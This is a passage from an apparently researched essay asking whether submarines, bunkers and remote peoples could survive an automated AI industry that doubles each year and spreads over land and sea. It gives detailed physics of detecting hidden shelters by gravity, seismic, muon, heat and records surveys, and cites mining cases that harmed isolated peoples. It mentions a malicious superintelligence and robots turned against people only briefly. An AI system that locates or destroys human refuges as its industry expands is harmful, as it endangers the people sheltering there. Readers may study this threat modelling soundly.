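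Islands close to a continent would be among the first refuges lost. Removing 3 per cent of the ocean would lower sea level by more than 100 metres, about as far as in the last ice age, when people could walk from France to Britain and from Australia to Tasmania. Such islands would lose the water barrier that makes them refuges. A habitat 50 metres down would be on dry land sooner, after the removal of little more than 1 per cent. With 3 per cent gone, submarines would have lost their harbours but would still have the other 97 per cent of the ocean to hide in.

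The phrase "boiling the oceans", often used for the effect of unlimited industrial growth, makes the danger seem too remote if taken literally. An industry that released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun would need nearly a thousand years to boil the ocean dry, even if no heat escaped to space. Less than a fifth of that output would make large areas of land uninhabitable, and people on the surface would be dead before the deep sea was warm.

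This would give submarines some time, though perhaps not much. Most can go no deeper than about 400 metres. If all the heat from an industry at the 12-degree level stayed above that depth, the water there would warm by about 1 °C a year. If the heat output doubled every year, the water could warm by more than 30 °C in five years. Turchin and Green think a submarine could outlast a spell of 50 to 70 °C at the surface, but it would have to stay deep and might need to search for cold spots to keep its reactor safe.

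### Stripping the seabed

Much of the deep ocean floor is mud. In some places, usually at depths of four to six kilometres, potato-sized lumps called polymetallic nodules lie on top of it. They are rich in manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper. A mining machine would drive over the mud, scrape up the nodules with the top few centimetres of sediment, and send them up a pipe to a ship.

No company has begun mining the deep sea commercially. Associated Press' *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa* (2026) reports that the United States auctioned two leases there on 19 November 2026, and that the start-up Wetstone won both for the minimum bid of $3 million each. The leases allow surveys and planning, but mining would need further environmental review. Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026) gives their total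 area as 31.5 million acres, or about 127,000 square kilometres, so Wetstone paid 19 cents an acre. Eleven days after the auction, Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026) reported that a federal court had halted the government's Pacific mining plans because regulators had failed to assess the risk to endangered marine life.

The position in international waters is just as unsettled. The International Seabed Authority, a regulator associated with the United Nations, has worked on mining rules since 2014. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the authority again failed to finish them in July 2026 and will resume in March 2027. Forty-five countries want a moratorium or a pause. The Canadian firm The Metals Company has instead applied to the American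 government for a mining permit. Gibson Dunn's *US Moves to Reduce Deep-Sea Mining Permit Times Under New NOAA Rule* says the application covers 65,000 square kilometres. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision by mid-December. In Offshore Technology's *NOAA says deep-sea mining not going to wait for environmental impact certainty* (2026), Erik Noble, an official at the agency that will decide, says "we are not going to wait to try and figure everything out".

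Together, the two American leases and The Metals Company's application cover about 0.05 per cent of the ocean floor, about the same as the share of land occupied by surface mines. An AI industry would have a better reason to expand seabed mining for nickel than for copper. The geologist James Hein and his colleagues estimated in 2013 that the richest nodule field, between Hawaii and Mexico, contains some 270 million tonnes of nickel and 230 million tonnes of copper. The nickel is nearly twice the amount in reserves on land, but the copper is less than a twentieth of what Binder's land-covering solar panels would need. The field occupies a little over 1 per cent of the ocean floor, so an industry could mine all of it and leave most of the seabed undisturbed.

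A nodule harvester would pass kilometres below a submarine, which would have to avoid only the ship and its pipe. The harvester would be much more dangerous to the stores of food and spare parts that Turchin and Green suggest leaving on the seafloor. People are unlikely to live at such depths, because a habitat there would have to withstand 400 times atmospheric pressure. The Aquarius laboratory off Florida, where scientists have stayed for days or weeks at a time, is less than 20 metres down. Sand dredgers would threaten a shallow habitat like that more than nodule harvesters would. According to the United Nations Environment Programme, dredgers already take about six billion tonnes of sediment a year from the sea. Dredging also wears away low, sandy islands but hardly affects high, rocky ones.

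### What cooling intakes do to fish

Power plants kill large numbers of animals just by drawing in water. The Congressional Research Service's *Cooling Water Intake Structures* explains that larger animals get stuck against the screens at the mouth of an intake (impingement). Eggs, larvae and other small organisms pass through the screens into the pumps and pipes (entrainment), where heat, chemicals or physical stress kills most of them.

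American power plants withdraw 201 billion gallons of water a day, seven times the output of all the world's desalination plants, though much of it comes from rivers and lakes. Water & Wastes Digest's *EPA Finalizes Cooling Water Intake Standards* puts the number of fish, crabs and shrimp that die at American intakes at 2.1 billion a year. That is roughly one for every 130 cubic metres the power plants take in.

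The usual intake screen rotates out of the water so that a spray can wash the fish off, and better versions return them to the sea. Slowing the inflow to half a foot (15 centimetres) a second lets many fish swim away. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the best controls on impingement would reduce total deaths by at most 31 per cent, because they do little for eggs and larvae. Recirculating the cooling water works much better, cutting withdrawals by at least 95 per cent, according to EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System* (2014).

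The EPA still decided against requiring recirculation at every existing plant, partly because of the cost and the lack of space at some sites. The rule it did adopt was expected to add about a dollar a year to a household's electricity bill, yet it took decades of lawsuits. Some operators had protected fish voluntarily, but the EPA found that too few had done so where it mattered most. This part of the comparison carries over best to an AI industry, because the operators had nothing against fish, but most would not spend money to save them until a law required it.

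Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in south-west England, shows how local the danger is. Its two tunnels will take in 120,000 litres of water a second, according to *Hinkley Point C ultrasonic fish deterrent trials successful* (2026). The Rivers Trust's *Attacking nature protections with fudged figures is not the solution* gives only a third as much, 3.5 billion litres a day, but the plant would warm that flow by about 35 °C, compared with a more plausible 12 °C for the larger flow. Even so, Hello Rayo's *Trials show Hinkley Point C's acoustic fish deterrent is 'highly effective'* reports the operator's statement that fish will be able to escape from as close as two metres, in a channel 20 kilometres wide.

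The operator has also tested an ultrasonic deterrent. EDF Energy's *Trials show Hinkley Point C's acoustic fish deterrent highly effective* reports that 14 tagged shad came within 30 metres of the intake heads with the sound off, and one with it on. The company expects the plant to kill 44 tonnes of fish a year without the deterrent. The Rivers Trust says the company's modelling puts fish deaths far too low. It is hard to agree on such numbers in advance, even for a single plant whose opponents can inspect its plans.

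The comparison with a submarine fails mainly because of size. An American missile submarine is 170 metres long, too big to enter a cooling tunnel or pass through the bars that keep logs out of the pumps. It can also detect an intake and leave. But the crew are worse off than the fish in one respect, because a lost submarine has no replacement, while a species that lays millions of eggs can survive the loss of billions of young every year.

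### Submarines as refuges

Turchin and Green propose starting with existing vessels. They count 130 to 150 nuclear submarines worldwide and guess that 35 to 70 are at sea at any moment. Stocking them with seeds, books and tools and adding more women to their crews would turn some into modest refuges at little cost. Refitting a retired Ohio-class missile submarine would be a further step, costing perhaps a billion dollars.

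Food usually limits submarines to about three months under water, and this is the easiest limit to extend. An Ohio-class submarine carries 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each. Replacing them with the same weight of supplies would give each of 155 crew members 5 kilograms a day for five years. The same weight of dry rice, at 600 grams per person per day, would provide enough calories for more than 40 years, although the crew would not stay healthy on rice alone.

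Maintenance is harder to do without. Marine life grows on the hull, salt water corrodes it, and machinery breaks in ways that only a dockyard can repair. Turchin and Green estimate that a submarine could go about five years at most without an overhaul in port, although its reactor could run for 15 to 20. They suggest keeping the submarine still in deep water near its port to reduce wear, and carrying more spare parts and metal 3D printers. Nobody has tested how long a crew could keep a submarine running this way.

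Five years at sea may be long enough to outlast a passive disaster. Most of the soot from a nuclear winter would have settled by then, and the dockyards would still be there. But if a submarine returned every five years, an industry that doubled every year would be 32 times as large on its first return, about 1,000 times as large on its second and 33,000 times as large on its third. Harbours would be among the first places such an industry would take over, because they have cranes, flat land, scrap steel and cooling water, and this could leave a crew that was safe at sea with nowhere to repair the submarine.

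Turchin and Green's most ambitious scheme gives each of about ten purpose-built submarines its own uninhabited "port island" with docks, stores and fertile ground, perhaps in the Pacific or at Kerguelen or South Georgia in the far south. They price the scheme at $200 billion and expect it to keep 2,000 to 5,000 people independent of the rest of the world for 50 years. Remote volcanic islands with little ore are a sensible choice if industry expands to where the metals are, but they offer no protection if it covers all land. An industry that doubled every year could do that well within the 50 years.

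The novelist David Brin suggested instead pairing a submarine with a larger base moored under water, which would hold more people and supplies and could be towed elsewhere. This would reduce the need for land, but the base would also need repairs and could not avoid a dredger or a hot outfall while moored.

Turchin and Green put the chance that submarines would ensure human survival at 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the disaster, and they think no refuge would survive a malicious superintelligence. They are more hopeful about a computer virus that turned the world's robots against people, because the attack would end when the robots ran out of energy and spare parts, and submarines could wait in remote waters until then. An industry that makes its own energy and spare parts would not run out of them, so submarines could not rely on waiting.

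## What a resource survey would detect

Prospectors arrive before miners and cover far more ground. Scientific American's *Mining companies are using cosmic rays to find critical minerals* reports that fewer than five in every 1,000 precious-metal prospects become productive mines, so prospectors examine more than 200 places for each mine. New mines between 2002 and 2023 took an average of 15.7 years to go from discovery to production. An automated industry would be quicker, but it would still have to find ore before digging it. A survey might therefore reveal a refuge years before any excavator arrived, or reveal one beneath land that nobody ever mined.

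Apart from drilling, survey methods are indirect. According to a National Academies volume, the surveyor measures a disturbance in a field such as gravity or magnetism and infers what the ground contains. The same disturbance often has several possible causes, and a bunker is seldom the most likely one.

### Gravity

Gravity is slightly weaker above a cavity because the missing rock no longer pulls. For a spherical cavity of radius R, centred at depth z in rock of density ρ, the drop directly above it is

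Δg = (4/3)πGR³ρ / z²,

where G is the gravitational constant. An empty sphere with a radius of 10 metres, centred 100 metres down in granite, lowers gravity by about 7.5 microgal, or less than eight parts in a billion. Happer, Cornwall and colleagues (1999), in *Characterization of Underground Facilities*, put the limit of a good gravimeter at about 10 microgal when it stands still and 1 microgal with very careful use. On a moving vehicle or aircraft the limit is about 1,000. They wrote their study for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, and it remains a useful public guide to finding bunkers.

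Another instrument, the gradiometer, measures how quickly gravity changes with height. Its unit is the eotvos (E), a change of 0.1 microgal per metre. Gradiometers show the edges of a cavity more sharply, but their signal fades with the cube of the depth instead of the square.

| Depth of the sphere's centre | Drop in gravity (microgal) | Change in gradient (E) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 190 | 190 |
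| 50 m | 30 | 12 |
| 100 m | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 250 m | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 km | 0.075 | 0.0015 |

The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) puts many command centres and missile tunnels at depths of 100 to 400 metres. Most are less than 250 metres deep, but a few are at 500 or even 700. A chamber twice as large in every dimension produces eight times the gravity signal at the same depth, so a gravity survey might detect a large hall at 250 metres but probably not a small one.

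Detection is harder in the field because gravity falls by about 3 microgal for every centimetre of height. A surveyor who gets a station's height wrong by 2.5 centimetres makes an error as large as the signal from the sphere at 100 metres. A gravity survey also can't distinguish a cavity from a larger volume of slightly lighter rock. A ball of rock 30 metres in radius and 100 kilograms per cubic metre lighter than its surroundings has exactly the same effect at every point on the surface as an empty sphere 10 metres in radius in the same place. Weathered or fractured granite can easily be that much lighter.

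Quantum sensors have improved on older instruments near the surface. In *Quantum sensing for gravity cartography*, Stray, Lamb and colleagues (2022) dropped two clouds of cold rubidium atoms, one a metre above the other, and used lasers to compare how they fell. Ground vibration affects both clouds alike, so it cancels out. The team moved the sensor in half-metre steps along an 8.5-metre line over a utility tunnel, two metres square, beneath a road. The tunnel's signal was eight times the noise, and they located its centre to within about 20 centimetres horizontally. However, the tunnel was less than two metres down, and the team already had the plans for it.

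Their sensor's uncertainty was 20 E, which equals the signal from the sphere in the table at a depth of about 42 metres. They expected sensitivity to improve by a factor of 10 to 100 within five to ten years. Because the signal falls with the cube of distance, even a hundredfold improvement would extend that depth to only about 200 metres.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer*, put a similar instrument in a minivan and drove it into a small wood behind their institute in Wuhan, where they had noticed an underground entrance and suspected an air-raid tunnel. The readings showed two hollows side by side, with a signal 57 times the noise. An ordinary gravimeter had found only one vague dip. To learn what the hollows were, the team asked the building's managers to let them in, and found a basement room and a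 water reservoir. They had predicted the depth of the water to within a few centimetres.

The roof of that room was half a metre below the ground. In the laboratory the instrument was stable to about 0.5 E, in principle enough to detect the sphere at 100 metres, but two surveys of the wood on consecutive days differed by 15 E on average. A moderate breeze rocked the van enough to interrupt the work, and levelling took up to five minutes at some points.

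These delays matter less to an industry with plenty of machines. Covering the world's land with a grid of stations 100 metres apart would take 15 billion stations. If each station took ten minutes, a million instruments would finish in under four months. An AI could carry out such a survey long before it could dig up a continent. But most ore bodies are much bigger than a bunker, so it could find them with far fewer stations.

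### Seismic waves, magnetism, electricity and radar

In a seismic survey, an explosion or a vibrating plate sends waves into the ground and sensors called geophones record the echoes. An air-filled room reflects these waves strongly. Shorter wavelengths give a sharper picture, and in solid rock the wavelength is about 50 metres at 100 vibrations a second and 20 metres at 250. Rock absorbs the faster vibrations within 200 to 600 metres and soil within 20 to 60, according to Happer and colleagues. A chamber 20 metres across and 300 metres down might therefore return an echo but show no recognisable shape. Surveys that use natural tremors instead of explosions reach deeper, but their resolution is only 50 to 100 metres.

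Magnetic surveys detect iron, including the steel in reinforced concrete. A hundred tonnes of steel at a depth of 100 metres would change the magnetic field above it by very roughly 10 nanotesla, compared with the Earth's field of about 50,000. An aircraft can measure that change, but iron-bearing rocks often cause larger ones, and Happer and colleagues thought searching for such static disturbances was especially unpromising. They thought running machinery could be detected from about a kilometre away, depending on background noise. It is easier to recognise because its field alternates 50 or 60 times a second.

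Electrical methods send alternating currents through the ground and map how well it conducts. The current's reach is roughly

δ = 500 × √(ρ/f) metres,

where ρ is the resistivity of the ground in ohm-metres and f is the frequency. At 1,000 cycles a second, δ is 500 metres in dry granite (ρ = 1,000) but only 50 metres in wet shale (ρ = 10). The size of the target sets a second limit. Prospectors' experience, as Happer and colleagues report it, is that a structure shows up to a depth of about three times its diameter, or 60 metres for a chamber 20 metres across. A contractor had done better in Alaska, finding an abandoned mine tunnel 2.5 metres wide at a depth of 25 metres, but in very uniform rock and with detectors every four metres. A layer of chicken wire just under the surface would defeat the method.

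An empty room conducts electricity poorly, unlike the copper and nickel sulphides that prospectors look for. But a shelter full of steel, pipes and cables is magnetic and conductive, much like a body of nickel ore, so a surveyor could mistake it for ore and drill there.

Radar from the surface fades within a metre or two in wet clay and within a few tens of metres in dry sand or granite. It reaches much deeper in ice. In April 2024, a NASA aircraft crew testing a radar over Greenland were trying to map the bed of the ice sheet when they detected Camp Century, an American military base abandoned since the 1960s and now about 30 metres down. Its position was already on record, but the crew had not been looking for it. A resource survey could detect a shelter in the Antarctic ice in the same way.

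### Cosmic rays and satellites

Cosmic rays constantly create particles called muons in the upper atmosphere, and the fastest pass through more than a kilometre of rock. A detector below a cavity records extra muons from that direction because they cross less rock. Miners and archaeologists have made this technique work, although Happer and colleagues had earlier dismissed it as completely impractical for finding underground structures.

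For *Hidden chamber discovery in the underground Hellenistic necropolis of Neapolis by muography* (2023), Tioukov, Morishima and colleagues placed detectors 18 metres beneath a crowded district of Naples for several weeks and found a previously unknown burial chamber. *Three-dimensional muon imaging of cavities inside the Temperino mine (Italy)* reports signs of two cavities missing from the mine's maps. In *Muon Tomography for High-Resolution Void Mapping* (2024), the Canadian company Ideon describes mapping a tunnel 2.5 metres wide and about 35 metres below the surface, using detectors in older workings underneath.

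All these detectors were underground already, and surveyors elsewhere would have to drill holes for them. The holes can be narrow, as *Emerging downhole sensing technologies for mineral exploration* describes borehole detectors about 60 millimetres wide and 2.2 metres long. Such a detector can pick up cavities far outside its hole, so one hole can replace many. But measurements deep underground are slow, because few muons get that far down. By a rough estimate, a borehole detector 300 metres down would need about a year to pick out a chamber 20 metres wide and 200 metres above it, and an industry that doubled in size every year might not wait that long.

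Satellites can measure how the ground surface moves, though they cannot see into rock. NASA's *NISAR Mission Overview* describes an American-Indian radar satellite, launched in July 2025, that covers the world's land and ice every 12 days. The satellite can resolve details of 3 to 10 metres, and comparing two of its passes reveals ground movements of a few centimetres. New tunnels often cause movements of that size. At Willington Quay in England, the clay above a tunnel 4.25 metres wide and 13 metres deep sank by 2 centimetres in three weeks and by 8 centimetres in a year and a half. A bunker deep in granite causes much less movement, and a bunker that finished settling in the 1960s no longer causes any.

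Construction leaves other traces. Digging out even the 10-metre sphere produces 11,000 tonnes of rock, or some 450 lorry loads, that must be put somewhere. Happer and colleagues rated comparing images over time as a promising method because it can reveal waste rock, new roads, power lines and entrances.

Refuges on the surface have no rock covering them. NISAR's longer radar waves pass through cloud. They also pass through forest canopy, according to NASA Earthdata's *NISAR L-Band Data Released, Expanding Record of Surface Changes* (2026). A forest people's village and gardens, or a new settlement on an empty island, could show up in images made for studying crops or landslides.

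### Drilling

A drill that breaks into a room leaves little doubt about the cavity. The bit drops and the drilling fluid drains away. If the holes form a square grid with spacing s, and a circular shelter of radius r is no wider than the spacing, the chance that a hole hits it is the shelter's area divided by the area of one grid square,

P = πr²/s².

The table applies this to a shelter 50 metres across, assuming that every hole goes deep enough.

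| Distance between holes | Holes per square kilometre | Chance of hitting the shelter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1 | 0.2% |
| 200 m | 25 | 5% |
| 100 m | 100 | 20% |
| 50 m | 400 | 79% |
| 35 m | about 800 | 100% |

Shape matters less than one might expect. A tunnel four metres wide and 500 metres long has nearly the same floor area as the round shelter, so a grid of randomly placed holes would hit it about the same number of times on average, though sometimes more than one hole would hit it.

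Drilling the 35-metre grid with holes 10 centimetres wide removes about one part in 160,000 of the ground to the depth of the holes. Judging by rock removed alone, an industry could drill into every such shelter on land more than 17 doublings before it could dig them all up. Drilling uses more energy per kilogram of rock than blasting, which narrows the gap by a few doublings.

Companies drill this densely only where they have already found ore and want to know its extent. Early holes may be a kilometre or more apart. Drilling would probably reach a bunker inside a copper deposit before excavation did, but a bunker in barren granite might never be reached by either. A drill hole ten centimetres wide is enough to let in water or bad air and ruin the seal of a shelter built to keep out a microbe.

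### Heat, air and noise

An occupied refuge is easier to find than an empty cavity because it gives off heat. One hundred people using 1 kilowatt each produce 100 kilowatts, more than the 65 kilowatts or so that flow from the Earth's interior through a square kilometre of continent. Rock insulates too well to carry that much heat away from a small chamber, so the occupants must pump most of it out.

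If the occupants release their waste heat into the air, they need to blow out about eight cubic metres of air a second, 10 °C warmer than it came in. A heat-sensing camera on an aircraft could pick up such a vent at once on a cool night. The warm air also makes the scenery behind it shimmer when viewed from the ground. Happer and colleagues estimated that an observer with a small telescope three kilometres away could easily notice this, though the effect almost vanishes from overhead because the ground is too close behind the warm air.

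Heat that travels through the rock gives away much less. From a depth of 100 metres it would take centuries to arrive. Even if all 100 kilowatts could escape that way, they would add at most

Q/(2πz²) = 1.6 watts per square metre

at the surface, where Q is the heat released and z is the depth. This might warm the ground by 0.15 °C, much less than the difference between a sunny slope and a shaded one.

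Heat is harder to detect when it is released into water than into air. The same 100 kilowatts would warm a brook carrying 10 litres a second by 2.4 °C, which a survey of springs might catch, but it would warm a river carrying 10 cubic metres a second by only a few thousandths of a degree. A refuge beside a large river, or in the sea, would therefore be much harder to find by its heat.

Each person also breathes out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day. If the ventilation supplied 10 litres of fresh air a second per person, the air leaving the shelter would contain more than twice the normal concentration. A sensor at the vent would detect this easily, but the increase would be hard to detect a few hundred metres downwind.

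Fans, pumps and generators shake the rock. Happer and colleagues give a formula for the resulting speed of the ground,

A ≈ 2.5 × (100/R) × √P micrometres a second,

where R is the distance in metres and P is the power, in watts, that gets into the ground as sound. Absorption reduces this further. A pump that put a thousandth of a watt into the rock would move ground 100 metres away at about 0.08 micrometres a second. That is within the reach of an ordinary geophone in a quiet place, if the pump runs steadily and the computer has time to average out the background. Several geophones could then locate the pump by comparing when the vibration reached each of them. The distances are short, up to a kilometre at best, so the sensors would have to be nearby for some other reason.

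A mineral survey could record signs of a hidden refuge. Prospectors leave geophones out for days or weeks to record natural tremors, and their data would contain the hum of any machinery below. They usually filter out such hum because it hides the signal from the rock. But geothermal prospectors look for places where warmth escapes from the ground, so they would have a reason to visit a warm vent on a cold hillside.

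### Records

People have often found hidden shelters by asking other people. South Korean and American forces spent years searching for North Korean tunnels under the demilitarised zone, with hundreds of staff, a fleet of drilling rigs, geophones and aerial photographs. Between 1974 and 1990 they found four, although defectors said about a dozen were complete by the 1970s. Happer and colleagues attribute the finds mainly to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck. The searchers mostly used drilling and geophysics to pinpoint tunnels in places somebody had already named, and anything deeper than 30 metres was very hard to find without a tip. The North Koreans had also fired artillery to cover the sound of their blasting.

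An AI running the economy would have few defectors to question, but it would inherit records that reveal shelters. Shelter builders order concrete, blast doors, air filters and generators, and apply for permits and insurance. Private firms keep customer lists, and Swiss authorities keep registers of shelters. An AI might read such records to locate scrap steel, check who owned a site or avoid a buried gas pipe, and learn about a refuge in the process.

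Electricity bills are especially revealing, because a refuge that drew 100 kilowatts from the grid all year would use about as much as 80 American homes. A salvage crew pulling up copper cable could follow it to the refuge's door. If the plans omitted the cable, a survey aircraft might still find it. Happer and colleagues learned of airborne sensors that could detect power lines from up to 40 kilometres away and as deep as 100 metres underground.

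Mining companies already use AI to read old records for new purposes. *AI review uncovers historic copper mineralisation targets for Botswana Minerals* (Nkomfe, 2026) describes a system that went through more than a gigabyte of geological reports, some over 50 years old. It found evidence of copper in cores from holes that earlier companies had drilled for uranium and diamonds. *KoBold's AI Is Reading Colonial-Era Drill Logs to Find Lithium* (Whitehead, 2026) describes similar work by the American firm KoBold Metals in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An AI could read a note about an unexpected cavity in one of those logs as easily as a note about lithium.

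A refuge would leave fewer records if its occupants built it themselves, stocked it before the AI took over, and never connected it to the grid. Peoples who avoid outsiders leave almost no records of their own, though governments and missionaries have written about many of them.

### How much has been surveyed so far

Radar satellites come closest to complete coverage. NISAR has collected data over nearly all of the world's land since August 2025, according to Alaska Satellite Facility's *Available NISAR Data*, and fully checked data have been public since 6 November 2026. NASA JPL (2026), which built the satellite's main radar, reports that the mission's computers had produced about 236,000 maps of ground movement by 1 June 2026. Any AI could use this archive without launching a satellite of its own.

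The seabed is less well known. Seabed 2030 (2026), an international mapping project, announced in April that ships and other sources had mapped 28.7 per cent of the ocean floor, or about 104 million square kilometres. The mapped area had grown by almost five million square kilometres in the past year, and at that rate the rest would take another 50 years. The project aims for only one depth reading per 100-metre square in shallow water and per 800-metre square in the deepest, so a habitat 50 metres long could lie on mapped seabed without appearing on the map. A submarine would appear only if the survey ship passed over it, and its crew would hear the ship's sonar from far away.

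There is no comparable world figure for the density of geophysical surveys on land, but Australia is one of the best-surveyed countries. Gravity stations in its basic national grid are about 11 kilometres apart, and the government's electromagnetic survey flights follow lines about 20 kilometres apart. At those spacings, a randomly placed shelter has about one chance in 4,000 of lying within 100 metres of a gravity station and one in 100 of lying that close to a flight line. Companies survey much more closely around promising deposits. Elsewhere, the surveys done so far would probably not detect a bunker 200 metres down.

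AI is making such surveys more productive. Scientific American reports that early work by KoBold and the Australian company Earth AI has led to discoveries of copper and palladium. Fleet Space Technologies' *AI trained on ten million synthetic Earths outperforms conventional copper estimates* (2026) describes a success at the Valeriano copper project in Chile. Fleet's backers include In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies.

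Better prediction could make refuges safer or easier to find. An AI that can locate copper from sparse data drills fewer useless holes, so it is less likely to hit a shelter in barren rock. But it could also detect a shelter from faint signals that human analysts would have discarded. Whether it recognizes one depends largely on its training. If none of the ten million artificial Earths contained a bunker, a model trained on them would probably classify one as a patch of low-density rock.

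### Caves, old mines and data nobody looks at

Most underground cavities are not refuges. Limestone and similar rocks, where most caves form, cover about 15 per cent of the world's ice-free land. The United States alone has half a million abandoned mines, by a common estimate. The National Research Council counted about 10,000 hardened or deeply buried facilities in the territory of potential American adversaries, and only a fifth of them had a major strategic function.

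Suppose, for illustration, that a survey finds 50 caves and old mines for every occupied refuge. A cavity picked at random then has a 2 per cent chance of being a refuge. Suppose also that 95 per cent of refuges give off warm air, but only 1 per cent of other cavities do. A cavity that gives off warm air then has about a 66 per cent chance of being a refuge. If it also hums at the frequency of electrical machinery, and this second test has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, the chance passes 99 per cent. False alarms therefore do little to protect a refuge from an AI that compares several surveys. They protect a refuge much better if it is sealed and silent, and best if it is also in an old mine among thousands of others.

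An AI looking only for ore might never make the comparison. Metal prospectors use gravity surveys to find unusually dense rock. An ore body 100 metres in radius, centred 300 metres down and 300 kilograms per cubic metre denser than its surroundings, raises gravity by over 90 microgal. A surveyor looking for such bodies can space the stations widely and treat a dip of 7.5 microgal as noise. The software that turns the readings into a model of the ground usually selects the smoothest model that fits, which removes small, sharp features like rooms.

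Miners start to care about cavities once they have chosen a site, because a truck can fall through the roof of one. Ideon, which sells equipment for finding them, says unexpected cavities cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At the Kennecott copper mine in Utah, its detectors mapped unknown voids left by more than a century of small-scale mining. A refuge in a rich deposit would therefore probably be found only after the AI had chosen to mine there.

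An industry that mined common rock would have even less reason to survey the ground first, because it would know roughly what granite contains without drilling for samples. It might check only that the ground could bear its excavators. If done carefully, that check would reveal a large shelter near the surface; otherwise, an excavator could break through the shelter's roof.

The measurements would still exist. The copper in Botswana went unnoticed in cores from uranium and diamond holes until someone had a reason to reread the old reports. A dip in gravity or a steady hum could likewise stay in an archive for years, and finding it would take a search of the files instead of another survey.

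## People and species already reached by extraction not aimed at them

After a survey finds a refuge, somebody still has to decide whether to dig. Mining and oil companies have often faced that decision in places where people or rare species lived, usually without wanting to harm them. The table lists seven cases on land. Power stations whose cooling intakes kill fish are a similar case at sea.

| Place | What the company sought | What was in the way | Known beforehand? | Outcome |
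|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halmahera, Indonesia | Nickel | Forest people who avoid outsiders | Yes, though the company disputes it | Mining continues |
| Bukit Panching, Malaysia | Limestone | A snail that lived nowhere else | Yes, to zoologists | Snail extinct |
| Juukan Gorge, Australia | Iron ore | Ancient rock shelters | Yes | Shelters destroyed |
| Lake Peigneur, United States | Oil | A working salt mine | Yes, but the drill was in the wrong place | Mine lost, all the miners escaped |
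| Mount Augustus, New Zealand | Coal | A snail that lived nowhere else | Yes | Ridge mined, snails moved |
| Yasuní, Ecuador | Oil | Forest people who avoid outsiders | Yes | Voters ordered an end to drilling |
| Niyamgiri, India | Bauxite | A hill sacred to the people living on it | Yes | Government refused the mine |

### Nickel under the forest on Halmahera

About 3,500 Hongana Manyawa, or People of the Forest, live on the Indonesian island of Halmahera. Some 500 of them are nomads who avoid outsiders. Their forest would be a good refuge from a pandemic, but the nickel beneath it is spread so thinly that miners have to clear the forest completely to extract it.

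Weda Bay Nickel, the world's largest nickel mine, has a 450-square-kilometre concession there. It belongs to the Chinese group Tsingshan, the French company Eramet and an Indonesian state company. *Recommendation to exclude Eramet SA from investment* (2025), written by Norway's Council on Ethics for the country's sovereign wealth fund, sets out what the owners knew. Eramet began prospecting in the late 1990s. In 2010 an environmental assessment described small family groups that avoided the island's other inhabitants, and predicted that these groups would largely avoid the mine too.

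Three years later, consultants hired for the project flew over the forest in a helicopter to look for houses. According to Survival International, which campaigns for indigenous peoples, the consultants reported that about 30 families were living in isolation east of the concession, on territory that overlapped it. They also asked how a company could seek consent from people who did not want contact. Mining began in 2019.

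Eramet says that none of the mine's studies confirmed that anyone lives in isolation inside the concession, and that campaigners leave out the doubts the researchers expressed. It adds that it is a minority shareholder and that Indonesia has no law on obtaining such consent. The Council on Ethics gave more weight to the 2010 assessment and pointed out that mining would affect isolated groups even if they all lived outside the concession.

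The mine has pledged to follow an industry standard that rules out new mines where people live in isolation. Its owners therefore have a strong reason to treat doubtful evidence of such people as no evidence, and people who avoid all contact are unlikely to correct them. Eramet says that if the mine's studies confirmed their presence, it would ask the mine not to contact them, but it does not say that the digging would stop.

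In June 2024 one family approached a mining camp to ask for food. Relatives who already had contact with outsiders told Survival International that the mine was destroying the forest the family lived on. The Jakarta Post's *Nickel rush for stainless steel, EVs guts North Maluku tribe's forest home* (2025) describes the people in a widely shared video of such a visit as emaciated.

By early 2025 the mine had developed 27 square kilometres. Survival International puts the isolated groups' territory at about 3,290 square kilometres, so the mine had taken less than 1 per cent of it. Other companies mine and log the same forest, and the damage extends beyond the pits. *Uncontacted Indigenous group under threat from nickel mining* (Heath, 2026) reports that the mining scheme is cutting roads deep into the forest and damming and diverting rivers. People who live off the land can evidently suffer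 from an industry long before it covers much of that land.

Contact may kill more people than hunger does. The Council on Ethics cites experience in Brazil, where common diseases killed between a third and a half of a people within five years of first contact. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) gives a typical toll of more than 80 per cent in the Brazilian Amazon. By either estimate, contact through a mine could kill a third or more of a group even if the mine never cleared the group's camp.

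The mine's owners have faced some consequences. The Jakarta Post's *Norway sovereign wealth fund drops Eramet over environmental fears in Indonesia* (2025) reports that the fund excluded the company, in which it had held shares worth 134 million kroner (about $12 million). Indonesian authorities also seized nearly 150 hectares of the concession, but they did so because the mine had no licence to use that forest.

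Survival International's *Ausgebremst*, the German edition of its report on Halmahera, credits the organisation's lobbying with getting the chemical company BASF to withdraw from a nickel-processing project with Eramet in 2024, but BASF cited changes in the nickel market. The same report found that mining concessions covered about 40 per cent of the isolated groups' territory. By June 2026, according to Heath, mining and logging concessions together covered more than half. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't show the concessions shrinking.

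### Uncontacted peoples elsewhere

Survival International counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries, nearly twice the estimate that Beckstead cited. It finds that resource extraction and similar businesses threaten 96 per cent of them. Logging threatens nearly 65 per cent, mining over 40 per cent and agribusiness over 20 per cent. Missionaries deliberately seek out more than one group in six.

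These figures come from Survival International, a campaigning organisation, and they count threats rather than deaths, so they are best read as a measure of exposure. The group warns that nearly half of these peoples could disappear within ten years.

Two events in November 2026 fit the pattern. Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026) reports that about 20 isolated Awá approached another people's village on 16 November. They wanted food, probably because their forest had been damaged, according to Rao's *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food* (2026). Mathieson's *Peru blocks the protection of 'uncontacted' Indigenous peoples' territory* (2026) reports that Peru's government blocked a proposal to protect the forests of the Mashco Piro, who may be the world's largest uncontacted people.

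### Snails that live on a single hill

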